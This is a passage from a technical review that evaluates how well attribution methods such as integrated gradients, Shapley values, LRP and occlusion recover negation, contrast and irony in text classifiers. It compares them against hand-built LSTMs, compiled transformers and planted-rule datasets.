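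This explains why Schnake and colleagues could match either dataset by changing which interaction terms they added up, as described in the section on negation. For the classifier in the table that uses only clause B, the terms inside clause A add up to 3, and including the terms that clause A shares with clause B brings the total to 0. Both totals are correct. If one attribution method agrees with SST better than another, that may be because it measures what the SST annotators were asked to judge.

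### Long passages of the opposite sentiment

In 2018, Murdoch and colleagues tested attributions on longer contrasts by comparing them with SST labels. They searched for reviews in which a phrase making up between one third and two thirds of the text had the opposite label to the whole review. They scored each of these phrases with the same five methods they used in their negation tests.

Integrated gradients gave 87% of the positive phrases a negative score. Murdoch and colleagues compared all five methods using a one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic. This is the share of negative phrases scoring below a cutoff minus the share of positive phrases below it, taken at the cutoff where the difference is largest. A value of 1 means all negative phrases scored lower than all positive ones, and 0 means no cutoff separates them in the expected direction. The table also shows how well each method's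 single-word scores correlate with the word weights of a logistic regression.

| Method | Correlation on single words | Separation of long phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gradient times input | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Occlusion | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.49 | 0 |

Integrated gradients were nearly the best method on single words and nearly the worst on long phrases. Doing well on single words therefore doesn't show that a method handles contrast well. Cell decomposition even scored negative phrases higher than positive ones.

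The 87% looks worse than the separation of 0.33 because it depends on where zero lies, which for integrated gradients depends on the baseline. Murdoch and colleagues used a row of full stops as the baseline, after much experimenting and advice from the method's inventors. If the LSTM scored a row of full stops as positive, all the phrase scores would tend to be too low, and many positive phrases would fall below zero while still scoring higher than negative ones. Such a shift would not change the separation statistic if it affected all phrases equally.

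As in the Yelp test, the standard of comparison favours contextual decomposition. But this probably doesn't explain the weak result for integrated gradients, because occlusion has the same disadvantage (it measures a phrase's effect in the sentence) and still reached 0.58. So positive and negative phrases seem to have affected this LSTM differently, and integrated gradients mostly failed to show the difference. Murdoch and colleagues had to add up word scores to get phrase scores from integrated gradients, so the total included any credit a word received for interactions outside the phrase.

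### Does the classifier follow the rule?

Schnake and colleagues searched for the logical query that best described a BERT classifier's output on 36 A-but-B sentences. For "Strange it is, but delightfully so", the best query was "delightfully" without "Strange it is". Across the sentences, 83.9% of the best queries required words from clause B and 93.5% excluded words from clause A. This suggested that the classifier could classify these sentences without clause A, which they then tested.

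They then ran the classifier on 410 such sentences, once in full and once with clause B alone. It got 347 right (84.63%) with the full sentence and 346 right (84.39%) with clause B.

This is better evidence than a convincing heatmap, because the result could have contradicted the explanation. However, nearly equal accuracy doesn't prove that the predictions were the same. The classifier made 63 errors on the full sentences and 64 on the shortened ones. If it misclassified no sentence in both forms, removing clause A changed 127 predictions. Clause A could also have moved many logits without changing the predicted class. Comparing each sentence's logits with and without clause A would show whether either happened.

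The choice of sentences probably helped too. Schnake and colleagues define their A-but-B sentences as those in which clause B has the target sentiment and clause A has the opposite. This definition excludes sentences such as the one about *Wasabi*, where readers take the overall sentiment from clause A.

Gupta, Bouadjenek and Robles-Kelly (2023), in *PERCY*, reached a much less favourable conclusion about other classifiers. They point out that a classifier can label "the casting was not bad but the movie was horrible" correctly by reacting to "bad", without using the "but" at all. Their PERCY score is meant to detect this. It uses word scores from LIME, SHAP or integrated gradients and calculates the contribution of each clause as

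P(positive) × (sum of its positive word scores) + P(negative) × (sum of its negative word scores, without the minus sign)

When the classifier is confident, this is roughly the clause's support for the predicted class. A sentence passes if the prediction is correct, the clause that should determine the label contributes more than the other clause, and the difference is statistically significant. PERCY is the share of sentences that pass.

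Gupta and colleagues tested 40 classifiers, and none passed on 25% of the sentences. Their earlier study, *An Analysis of Logic Rule Dissemination in Sentiment Classifiers* (Gupta, Bouadjenek and Robles-Kelly, 2022), found the same limit for 16 classifiers tested with LIME alone. In the larger study, the classifier with the best LIME-based score on film reviews passed on 24.7% of sentences and was 82.2% accurate. A BERT-based classifier was 98.3% accurate but passed on only 22.7%. Across all classifiers, accuracy and PERCY were almost unrelated.

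The low scores don't necessarily mean that the classifiers ignored "but". The 2022 study found A-but-B sentences just by searching for the word, and many of them contain no clash of sentiment. One sentence in the 2023 study calls a film fine and rousing and says it is aimed at little kids "but with plenty of entertainment value". Both parts are favourable, so a classifier that relies mostly on the first part has made no mistake, but it still fails the test.

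The requirement of statistical significance is also very strict for short clauses. Suppose clauses A and B have ten words each. One word in B supports the prediction with a score of 1, one word in A supports it with a score of 0.2, and the other words score zero. B contributes five times as much as A, but a standard t-test on the word scores gives a p-value of about 0.45, far above the 0.05 limit. Sentiment often depends on one or two strong words, so a classifier could follow the rule and still fail the significance requirement most of the time.

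Gupta and colleagues report that the three attribution methods rank the classifiers similarly, and they conclude that PERCY is robust. The agreement may not show this, because LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients can share an error, as they did when all three gave "good" a score of zero in "not good". The gap between the published scores is also suspiciously constant. On the film reviews, the integrated gradients score is between 0.0300 and 0.0302 below the LIME score for all twelve convolutional networks built on ELMo, BERT or a BERT variant called SentiBERT. Separate measurements on more than a thousand sentences would be unlikely to differ so uniformly.

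PERCY was designed to test classifiers and assumes that the attributions are right, so it can't serve as evidence that attributions recover contrast. A low score could come from either the classifier or the attribution method.

Thogesan, Nugaliyadde and Wong (2025), in *Integration of Explainable AI Techniques with Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability*, applied SHAP to a BERT classifier at several layers. In one A-but-B sentence, the writer admits that the two lead actors are unusual choices for a romance, but credits them with "a fresh, quirky charm". That phrase scored negative at the embedding layer, and Thogesan and colleagues suggest that the layer associates such words with criticism. The phrase scored positive at a later layer, which they attribute to context. Both explanations are possible, but they would have explained the opposite result just as easily.

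Ordinary SHAP gave "but" a negative score in the same sentence, which is favourable. If the classifier used "but" to cancel an unfavourable clause A, the word should have a positive score, by the calculation above with the signs reversed. The negative score might mean that the classifier treats "but" as a sign of criticism wherever it occurs. It might also mean that the classifier did not treat clause A as unfavourable, since being an untypical romantic lead is not really a fault.

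### "Though", "although" and "despite"

In a concessive sentence, the writer grants a point that doesn't change the verdict. The 2023 PERCY study by Gupta and colleagues covers two concessive words, "though" and "while", along with "but" and "yet". They expect clause B to determine the verdict in "A but B" and "A yet B", and clause A to determine it in "A though B" and "A while B", as in "You are having an amazing time though we are having this awful pandemic".

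This comparison could show whether a classifier uses the meaning of both words or just gives more weight to the end of a text, which would work well on "but" and badly on "though". However, the study's main results combine all four words. The film reviews also seem to contribute nothing on "though", because their 1,078 test sentences match the number the 2022 study counted for "but" alone. If so, the evidence on the other words comes only from tweets.

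Keyword search also works less well for these words. "While" often refers to time instead of contrast, and the study's example, about people who aren't social distancing while there's a global pandemic, can be read either way. "Though" can come first, as in "Though the plot is thin, the cast is superb". The main clause is then at the end, and a program that splits the sentence at "though" finds nothing before it.

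"Although" has the same problem, which Gupta and colleagues mention only as a limitation. In "Although he was tired, he went for a run and felt better", they find it unclear whether the run or feeling better should count as the main point. "Despite" is also difficult because a noun phrase usually follows it instead of a clause. In "despite a superb cast, the film drags", a clause-based test would miss the praise in "superb cast".

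None of these studies tests attributions on "although" or "despite" separately. The clearest way to do so would be with sentences that keep the same two clauses and change only the connecting word and the order:

- "The plot is thin, but the cast is superb."
- "Although the plot is thin, the cast is superb."
- "The cast is superb, although the plot is thin."

All three concede the thin plot and favour the film. If a classifier gives them about the same logit, the thin plot should have a similar effect in each. If its attribution score differs widely between them, the classifier might have reached the same logit in different ways, or the attribution method might be reacting to word order or to the fragments it creates.

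### Irony in the text and outside it

Some ironic sentences can be recognised by a clash between a favourable word and an unwelcome event, as in "Great, another delay". In 2013, Ellen Riloff and colleagues built an early detector that looked for this pattern of a positive phrase next to a negative situation. SemEval-2018 Task 3, a competition in detecting irony in English tweets, put irony based on such a clash in its own class, separate from other verbal irony and from descriptions of ironic situations.

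An interaction score can capture the clash in principle. The table gives invented logits for "positive" from two classifiers, one that detects the irony and one that classifies the words by their literal meaning.

| | Recognises the irony | Takes the words literally |
|---|---|---|
| "great" alone | 2 | 2 |
| "another delay" alone | −1 | −1 |
| Both together | −3 | 1 |
| Joint score | −4 | 0 |
| Shapley value of "great" | 0 | 2 |
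| Shapley value of "another delay" | −3 | −1 |

The first classifier treats "another delay" much as the earlier one treated "not". Its heatmap leaves "great" uncoloured, although the irony depends on that word. The joint score of −4 shows that the two parts affected the output together, but not that irony was the reason. The classifier might have learned to associate a fixed phrase containing "great" with complaints.

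Thogesan and colleagues give an example that resembles the literal classifier. Their BERT model classified a complaint as positive. The complaint begins "Oh great, another email", and the writer then claims to love waiting an extra week for an order placed two months ago. SHAP gave positive scores to "Oh great, another email" and "I just love waiting", and negative scores to "waiting an extra week" and "I ordered two months ago".

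The heatmap makes the mistake easy to understand. The model seems to have weighed literal praise against literal complaint and given the praise more weight. Thogesan and colleagues go too far when they conclude that their method identifies nuances such as sarcasm. The model missed the sarcasm, and their phrase scores are only sums of word scores, so they can't show whether "love" and "waiting" interacted weakly or not at all.

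Other irony depends on knowledge that the text doesn't state. *Irony Detection, Reasoning and Understanding in Zero-shot Learning* (2025) discusses a remark that calls the racing driver Max Verstappen a "clean driver". The words are all praise, so a reader has to know Verstappen's reputation for aggressive moves to see the irony. *Irony Detection for Dutch* (Maladry, Lefever and colleagues, 2022) explored adding common-sense knowledge to a detector for the same reason.

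An attribution can't identify this missing knowledge, because it divides the output among the words that are present, while what the model has learned about Verstappen is stored in its weights. Suppose a detector gives the remark a logit of 4 for "ironic" when the text contains both the name and "clean driver", and 0 when either is missing. The Shapley values are 2 for the name and 2 for the phrase, and the joint score is 4. These scores would be the same whether the detector had learned about the driver's reputation or only that the name and the phrase appear together in many ironic posts.

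Replacing Verstappen's name with that of a driver known for fairness would show whether the name affects the detector's output. To learn what the detector associates with the name, researchers would also have to examine the model's internals or test it on related sentences, such as sarcastic praise of Verstappen's patience.

Some ironic texts don't mention the situation that makes them ironic. "Lovely weather today" is sincere in sunshine and ironic in a storm. A detector that receives only these three words must give the same output in both cases, so no attribution could explain why one is ironic. Adding the context to the input solves this. If the detector also receives an earlier message about the storm, an attribution method can score that message and measure its interaction with "lovely".

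### Attributions for irony detectors

Attribution methods applied to irony detectors often give high scores to words and symbols that have little to do with irony. *A Survey in Automatic Irony Processing* (2022) describes 2021 work by Buyukbas and colleagues, who used SHAP and LIME and found that punctuation and strong words were important.

*Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance* (2025) examined Llama-2-13b, an open language model from 2023 that slightly outperformed people on political comments from Reddit. Integrated gradients typically credited uninformative tokens, such as line breaks and the marker at the beginning of the text. The paper also used SHAP, but only one person interpreted the scores. This procedure could not show whether the model used the line breaks or integrated gradients credited them by mistake. Removing the line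 breaks and measuring the change in the output would be a simple first check.

High scores for punctuation may well be accurate. Many irony datasets come from posts whose authors added a tag such as #sarcasm or #irony, which researchers use as the label and then delete from the text. Related tags such as #yeahright can remain, along with punctuation habits common in ironic posts. A detector can learn these instead of the irony, much as the newsgroup classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues examined in 2016 learned to rely on the word "Posting".

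Leftover tags can also make a good detector look bad. Suppose a detector gives a logit of 4 for "ironic" if it finds #yeahright, the combination of "great" and "delay", or both, and 0 otherwise. The scores for "Great, another delay #yeahright" are as follows.

| | "great" | "delay" | "#yeahright" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| Shapley value after deleting the tag | 2 | 2 | – |

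Occlusion finds nothing, because removing any single word leaves enough evidence of irony. The Shapley values suggest that the detector relies mainly on the tag, but the last row shows that it would have recognised the irony without the tag. A heatmap for a text with leftover tags is therefore little evidence of how the detector would handle a clean text.

Removing punctuation can make a text ungrammatical. Without its comma, "Great, another delay" becomes "Great another delay", which no longer marks "great" as an exclamation. A high score for the comma could mean that the detector uses it to recognise the exclamation, that commas are common in ironic posts, or that the detector is unreliable on ungrammatical text.

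There appears to be no controlled test of attributions on irony, in which researchers know beforehand which words the detector uses and check whether the scores identify them. *A Fine Line Between Irony and Sincerity*, by Maladry, Lefever and colleagues, comes closest. They looked for words unusually common in ironic texts, including positive adjectives, intensifiers and topic-specific nouns, then replaced such trigger words and compared the detector's predictions before and after. This tests whether a detector depends too much on the triggers, but it doesn't test whether SHAP or LIME would have found them.

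*Human and System Perspectives on the Expression of Irony* (Maladry, Cignarella and colleagues, 2024) extends an English irony dataset with human judgments of how likely each text is to be ironic and which words suggest irony. Researchers can compare those words with the ones a classifier's attributions highlight, but this measures the attributions' plausibility, not their faithfulness.

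## Ground truth from networks built by hand

If an attribution method gives a comma a high score when applied to an irony detector, the comma may matter to the detector, or the method may be wrong. Someone who has set every weight in the network by hand can tell which, because they already know how the network works.

Controlling only the training data gives a weaker guarantee of which features a network uses. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained an image classifier on pictures in which objects at the centre and at the edge were both meant to determine the label. The classifier reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. A heatmap that left out the centre would therefore have been correct, although it would have looked wrong to anyone who knew only how the data was designed.

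### Four networks for letter puzzles

Hao built four small LSTMs in 2020 that read strings of letters or brackets. All four solve their tasks perfectly.

| Task | How the network solves it | Scores Hao expected |
|---|---|---|
| Are there more *a*'s than *b*'s? | One counter, which goes up for *a* and down for *b* | About equal in size, with opposite signs for *a* and *b* |
| Does the string contain *a* before *b*, *b* before *c*, *c* before *d* or *d* before *c*? | Seven counters | Nonzero only for letters that belong to such a pair |
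| The same | A finite-state automaton | The same |
| Which closing bracket must come next? | A stack of the unclosed brackets | Largest for the last unclosed bracket |

The pair task is the closest to negation. Other letters may come between *a* and *b*, so finding *a* before *b* in "acb" is like finding "not" before "good" in "not very good".

In the counter network for this task, four counters count the occurrences of each letter, and three count the *b*'s, *c*'s and *d*'s that complete a pair. An earlier *a* opens the input gate that lets the network count a later *b*. A finite-state automaton is a machine that is always in one of a fixed set of states and moves to a new state with each letter. Hao's version stores only its current state and the latest letter, and overwrites both at every step.

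Hao tested occlusion, saliency, gradient times input, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), with a zero vector as the baseline. On the counting task, gradient times input and integrated gradients gave the expected scores. Occlusion gave scores with the right signs but the wrong sizes. With Hao's weights, removing an *a* from "aaabb" lowers the output by 0.43, while removing a *b* raises it by only 0.30, because the network passes its counter through a curve that flattens as the count grows.

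Saliency gave every letter a score of zero because Hao added up the slopes for the two entries in each letter's vector, one for *a* and one for *b*, which are equal and opposite. Taking the length of the vector of slopes instead would have avoided the zeros, but would have given *a* and *b* the same positive score. The choice of target matters here too. When Hao explained the score for "no" instead of "yes", every heatmap was blank, because the "no" score is a constant that the network compares with its "yes" score.

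On the bracket task, all three gradient methods returned only zeros, and occlusion only sometimes found the right bracket. LRP highlighted the matching bracket but often gave smaller scores to the other unclosed brackets too. Hao expected only the last unclosed bracket to be highlighted, because it is the only one that matters to the task. But the network adds up all the unclosed brackets, with weights that double towards the top of the stack so that the last bracket always outweighs the rest combined. LRP's extra scores reflect that sum, so they are arguably more faithful than the expected heatmap.

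### One task, two networks, different heatmaps

The two networks for the pair task classify every string identically, but their heatmaps are very different. On the counter network, most methods gave positive scores to the letters in a pair and zero to the rest, though LRP missed the first letter of each pair. On the automaton, saliency, gradient times input and LRP gave nonzero scores only to the last letter of the string, and the integrated gradients scores showed no clear pattern.

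LRP's mistakes all arise because the version Hao used treats an LSTM's gates as constants and passes no credit back through them. In the counter network, the first letter of a pair acts only by opening a gate, as does every letter before the last in the automaton.

Occlusion goes wrong on the automaton for a different reason. Replacing a letter with a zero vector resets the automaton to its starting state, which also erases everything before that letter. Hao didn't test Shapley values, but both networks are simple enough for the values to be calculated by hand. The table gives the scores for "aacb" as shares of the output, with a zero vector in place of each absent letter.

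| | First *a* | Second *a* | *c* | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter network, occlusion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Counter network, Shapley value | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Automaton, occlusion | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Automaton, Shapley value | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

On the counter network, occlusion gives neither *a* any credit because either one is enough, while Shapley values match what Hao expected. On the automaton, both methods credit the irrelevant *c*, because replacing it with a zero vector erases the stored information about the *a*'s. If letters were deleted instead of replaced with zeros, the automaton would get the same attributions as the counter network. The difference comes entirely from how the two networks process a zero vector, which never occurs in a real string.

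Hao also ran a removal test on 100 random strings that contained a pair. The test deletes the highest-scoring letter, recomputes the heatmap, and repeats until no pair is left. The numbers are the average percentage of the string removed, so lower is better.

| Method | Counter network | Automaton |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| Occlusion | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| LRP | 64.3 | 96.0 |
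| Gradient times input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| Saliency | 97.8 | 96.0 |
| Random order | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Best possible | 42.7 | 42.7 |

Integrated gradients do almost as well as possible on one network and barely better than chance on the other, although both networks give the same answers. Someone with a trained network wouldn't know which case applied to it.

Any string of letters is valid input, so deletion never produces a fragment, which makes the test unusually clean. But it measures only whether high-scoring letters affect the output. Occlusion has the best result on the automaton even though it credits the *c* in "aacb".

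### Saturation

A network is saturated when its internal curves are so flat that its gradients are close to zero, as in the earlier example where the output rises to 1 and then stays flat.

In the counter network, Hao varied a setting u that multiplies each letter before it enters the curve. A larger u pushes the network further onto the flat part of the curve. For "accb", gradient times input gave only zeros once u reached 8. Integrated gradients, which was designed for this problem, still gave nonzero scores at u = 64.

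But their heatmaps differed visibly between the networks with u = 8, 16 and 64, although the amount each letter adds to a counter differs by less than 0.001 between these networks. Sundararajan and colleagues' axiom of implementation invariance requires equal attribution scores for networks that compute the same function. The three networks compute slightly different functions, so the results don't violate the axiom, but Hao concludes that the intuition behind it fails in practice.

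The network's published weights suggest a more mundane cause. The letters enter the network only after being multiplied by u, so a larger u makes the network go through the same sequence of intermediate outputs earlier on the line from the baseline to the real text. When calculated exactly, the integrated gradients for all three networks are about 0.50 for *a*, 0.26 for *b* and 0 for each *c*.

Software estimates the average slope from a limited number of points on the line. At u = 64, the gate that gives *a* its credit opens less than 1% of the way along, and almost all the change is over by 5%. Evenly spaced points can easily miss this change, so the heatmaps probably differ because the estimate is poor, not because the definition is flawed. Adding up the estimated scores is an easy check, because exact scores must sum to the change in output, which is 0.76 here.

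LRP also has a saturation problem. In the counting task, it gave zero to every letter in an opening stretch with equal numbers of *a*'s and *b*'s, such as the "aabb" in "aabbb". The counter is at zero after such a stretch, and LRP assigns credit in proportion to the stored value. Hao tested this explanation by making the gates less saturated, so that the counter ended up near zero instead of exactly at zero. At one setting, the network still classified all 1,000 test strings correctly, and LRP gave zero to every letter in these stretches in 22% of the strings. With more saturated gates, the figure rose to 99.8%.

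### A reader that reverses the next sentiment word

None of Hao's networks handles negation, but the same approach works for a small sentiment classifier. The classifier has two states, plain and reversing, and its logit is a running total.

| State | Reads "not" | Reads "good" | Reads "bad" | Reads any other word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | switches to reversing | adds 2 | subtracts 2 | no change |
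| Reversing | switches to plain | subtracts 2, switches to plain | adds 2, switches to plain | no change |

For "a not bad film with a good cast", the hand-built network reverses "bad" and adds 2, then adds another 2 for "good", giving a logit of 4. We know that "not" acted on "bad" and not on "good".

To calculate attributions, we still have to decide how the reader handles a missing word. It could skip the gap, as if the word had been deleted, or return to the plain state, as Hao's automaton does when it reads a zero vector. The choice affects only one row of the truth table.

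| Sentiment words and negations present | Gap skipped | Gap resets the state |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| "not" | 0 | 0 |
| "bad" | −2 | −2 |
| "good" | 2 | 2 |
| "not", "bad" | 2 | 2 |
| "not", "good" | **−2** | **2** |
| "bad", "good" | 0 | 0 |
| all three | 4 | 4 |

If the reader skips the gap where "bad" was, "not" reverses "good" instead. The scores follow from the table.

| | Occlusion, gap skipped | Shapley, gap skipped | Occlusion, gap resets | Shapley, gap resets |
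|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 4 | 1.33 | 4 | 2 |
| "bad" | 6 | 1.33 | 2 | 0 |
| "good" | 2 | 1.33 | 2 | 2 |

With skipped gaps, all three words have the same Shapley value, which gives no sign of a negation. Even the Harsanyi dividends are misleading here, because they include a joint term of −4 for "not" and "good". The reader never applied "not" to "good" in this sentence, though the term correctly describes what it would do if "bad" were missing. With resetting gaps, the only joint term is +4 for "not" and "bad", which matches what the reader did.

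So "bad" has no single correct score, even though we know exactly how the reader works. The score is −2 if it measures the word's own meaning, 0 if it is the Shapley value with resetting gaps, and 6 if it measures the effect of deleting the word. But once we choose a method and a treatment of gaps, only one score is correct, and software that returns any other score is wrong.

An LSTM made from Hao's components could implement this reader, with an automaton for the state and gated counters for "good" and "bad". "Not" would then affect the output only by opening and closing gates, so the version of LRP that Hao used would give "not" a score of zero, even though the network was built to negate.

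### Transformers compiled from programs

Hao's networks are LSTMs, and setting a transformer's weights one by one would be much more laborious. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) automates the job with a compiler, which translates a program into transformer weights. The program is written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Operations that move information between positions become attention layers, and operations on a single position become the feed-forward layers between them. Each variable in the program gets its own dimensions in the network's internal vectors, so a researcher can look up what every number in them means.

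A simple negation needs only a few such operations. One copies the previous word to each position, and another checks whether that word is "not" while the current word is "good". *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) compiles two programs for a rule of this form, *a* followed directly by *b*, into two transformers. One program checks for the pair directly, and the other first checks separately whether the previous letter is *a* and whether the current letter is *b*. The two transformers agree at all 98 positions in the 30 possible strings of up to four letters.

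Occlusion and Shapley values based on deletion would give the two transformers the same scores, because these methods use only the models' outputs on real strings. Lžičař instead compared interventions inside the networks. The intermediate directions the compiler named predicted the effect of an internal change on unseen strings almost perfectly, while the wrong named directions left a relative error of at least 0.67. At the final output step, however, 500 random pairs of directions did as well as the correct pair.

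Lindner and colleagues suggested testing gradient-based attribution on compiled models, but later work has mostly tested methods that score a network's internal parts. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) provides 121 programs with their compiled transformers. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) used programs like these to train 85 transformers that are more realistic than compiled ones, plus one based on a circuit from the literature. During training they swapped internal values between inputs, and penalised the network if its output didn't change as the program's would or if parts outside the intended circuit affected the output.

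Gupta and colleagues then tested whether several methods could find the connections in each circuit. A method that scores connections by their gradient at a single point did poorly. A version that uses integrated gradients did about as well as the best method, which tests connections by intervening on them. They noticed that the gradients in these networks were very small and suggest that this may be why the single-point method did poorly. If so, the problem that Hao found with letters in an LSTM also affects internal connections in a transformer, and averaging the gradients helps in both cases.

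Attribution methods were among the best at locating circuits in *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a larger benchmark that includes a model trained in the same way. But good results on internal connections don't show that a method scores input words correctly. No published test seems to have checked word attributions on a compiled transformer that handles negation. Baniecki and colleagues came close with their transformer for adding signed numbers, but they trained it instead of setting its weights.

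### Are hand-set weights too unlike trained ones?

One objection is that these networks are artificial. Most of the weights in a Tracr model are zero, its attention is all-or-nothing, and its variables never share dimensions, whereas variables in trained models often do. It also can't represent the gradual shifts in probability that language models make from one word to the next. *ALTA* (2024), a later compiler, has limited support for arithmetic and doesn't handle probabilities either. Hao's gates are far more saturated than the tasks require.

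Making the networks more realistic tends to make it less certain how they work. Lindner and colleagues used training to compress a compiled sorting model into fewer dimensions. The compressed model still sorted almost perfectly, but its layers no longer closely matched the original's, apparently because it encoded each item's target position differently. The original program therefore no longer described the model exactly. The *InterpBench* transformers resemble trained ones more closely, but Gupta and colleagues found that setting some parts outside the circuit to zero affected the output.

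Thurnherr and Scheurer reply that a method that can interpret trained transformers should also work on these simpler ones. Zhang and colleagues make a similar argument about attribution. People usually present an attribution method as suitable for a whole class of networks. One clear failure within that class therefore refutes the claim, but passing on a single network does very little to support it.

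The reply is strong against general claims of reliability, but Lindner and colleagues concede that a method might depend on something that real models have and compiled ones lack. They call tests on compiled models "a minimum bar rather than a full validation", but even as a minimum bar, the tests could occasionally reject a method that works on trained models.

Whether these failures would also occur in trained networks depends on their cause. LRP gives the first letter of a pair a score of zero because of its rule for gates, which applies to any LSTM, trained or not. Occlusion credited the *c* because it used a zero vector as the baseline. Zhang and colleagues found a similar sensitivity to the baseline in a hand-built image network with 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters, which counts coloured pixels on a dark grey background. Integrated gradients and occlusion passed their test when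 the baseline was exactly that grey and failed when it was black. For text, nobody knows which baseline would be equivalent to the grey. The blank heatmaps from saturated networks are weaker evidence about trained networks, which may be much less saturated.

Trained networks may also have more in common with compiled ones than is apparent from their weights. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) reversed the compilation process by extracting programs from small trained transformers. They often recovered a simple program when the transformer also worked on inputs longer than those it was trained on. These small models were trained on algorithmic and formal-language tasks, so the result provides little evidence about how a sentiment classifier handles "not".

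A direct comparison would run the same attribution methods on hand-built and trained networks for the same task. *XAI-Units* (2025) makes this possible with a software package that pairs synthetic data with handcrafted networks and also includes trained models. The paper warns that a method's performance on the handcrafted networks may not carry over to real ones.

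## Ground truth from planted rules and artificial languages

A hand-built network works in a known way, but it may be unlike any network that training would produce. Researchers can instead accept less certainty and train an ordinary model on data that it can classify only by relying on certain words, then check whether an attribution method finds those words. Jumelet and Zuidema call such a model a grey box because the data limits which cues it can use, even though nobody has worked out what its weights do.

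The method works only if the model cannot solve the task without the planted rule. The image classifier in *AttributionLab* solved its task another way and ignored the objects at the centre, so studies also need evidence that the model learned the rule.

### Spliced reviews and distant subjects

The loosest control comes from mixing texts whose labels are known. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, split test documents into sentences, shuffled them and joined them ten at a time. If a trained classifier classifies such a mixture as positive, the word with the highest score for "positive" should come from a positive review, and the explanation gets a hit if it does.

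With planted rules and artificial languages, nobody has to mark important words by hand. Hand-marked words show what people notice, which can differ from what the classifier uses. For example, in a collection of newsgroup posts, the surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times, 11 of them in posts about electronics. A classifier probably learns to associate the name with electronics. One explanation highlighted the name, but the human annotator didn't.

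Poerner and colleagues' other test uses subject-verb agreement. A network reads the beginning of a sentence, such as "the link provided by the editor above", and predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. The attribution method should give the subject, "link", the highest score, however far it is from the verb. The table shows how often each method does this for LSTMs. LIMSSE, Poerner and colleagues' variant of LIME, runs the classifier on strings of up to six consecutive words instead of deleting words at random.

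| Method | Spliced Yelp reviews | Spliced newsgroup posts | Subject of the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMSSE | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| LRP | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Gradient times input | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Occlusion | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Saliency (length of the slope vector) | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Random word | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
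| Always the word before the verb | – | – | 0.66 |

LIMSSE was among the best methods on spliced documents, but it was no better at finding subjects than always choosing the last word. Its short strings can't show how a distant noun fits into the sentence. LRP did well on both tests, and Poerner and colleagues recommend it and the related method DeepLIFT. Their version of LRP used the same rule for gates that made it fail on Hao's hand-built automaton, so their trained LSTMs probably didn't store the subject through gates alone.

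There is little evidence that the networks used the intended words. Poerner and colleagues discarded mixtures that the classifier assigned to a class none of the sentences came from, which removed up to 20% of the newsgroup mixtures. Otherwise they assumed that a positive classification comes from the positive reviews. They point out that a positive review may contain a complaint, and that in "few if any events in history", "few" is a reasonable clue to a plural verb although it isn't a noun.

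They argue that such exceptions make the absolute scores unreliable but leave comparisons between methods valid. This holds only if the exceptions affect all methods equally, but a method that correctly reported the network's use of "few" would score lower than one that simply favoured nouns.

Spliced documents are also a weak test of negation because any word from the correct review counts as a hit. If "not good" comes from a negative review, an explanation scores the same for highlighting "good" as for highlighting "not".

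### Subtraction as a test of order

*Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) used a task for which the expected attribution scores are known exactly. An LSTM reads a sequence of numbers, two of which are marked by their position in the input vector. It has to add the two marked numbers, or subtract the later one from the earlier one, and ignore the rest. For subtraction, the first marked number's score should equal its value, and the second's should equal the negative of its value.

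For each task, they trained 50 LSTMs with a single memory cell to a mean squared error below 0.0001, which a network can't achieve without using both numbers. Gradient times input, occlusion, LRP and contextual decomposition were all almost perfect on addition, but their performance differed on subtraction.

| Method | Correlation with the first number | Correlation with the second number | Share of attribution on the two numbers |
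|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 1 | −1 | 100% |
| LRP | 0.99 | −0.99 | 99% |
| Gradient times input | 0.98 | −0.99 | 98% |
| Occlusion | 0.99 | −0.69 | 25% |
| Contextual decomposition | −0.26 | −0.50 | 49% |

A network must keep track of which number came first to subtract, but not to add. "Not" poses a similar problem because its effect depends on what follows it. Arras and colleagues suggest that occlusion failed because the networks weren't trained on sequences with only one marked number, and that contextual decomposition failed because the gates were saturated. The result shows that contextual decomposition can fail badly when order matters, but it doesn't overturn Murdoch and colleagues' findings on negation, which came from much larger LSTMs.

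LRP's success may be just as specific to these tiny networks. The follow-up chapter *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) reports that LRP did worse on the arithmetic task when the LSTM had more memory cells.

Arras and colleagues also applied LRP to a sentiment LSTM, using 213 two-word phrases like "not good" that the LSTM had classified as negative. With "negative" as the target class, negation words scored 2.5 on average and positive words scored −1.4, both with the expected sign. This version of LRP assigns no relevance to gates, so "not" must have influenced the LSTM partly through the content the LSTM stored.

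### Shortcuts that need two words

Arithmetic sequences don't look much like text. Bastings and colleagues planted their rules in real film reviews and online comments instead. They copied some of the texts, inserted invented tokens at random positions and set each copy's label by one of three rules:

- **Single token:** "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1.
- **Token in context:** "#0" and "#1" determine the label only if a third special token is also present.
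- **Ordered pair:** "#0" before "#1" means label 0, and the reverse order means label 1.

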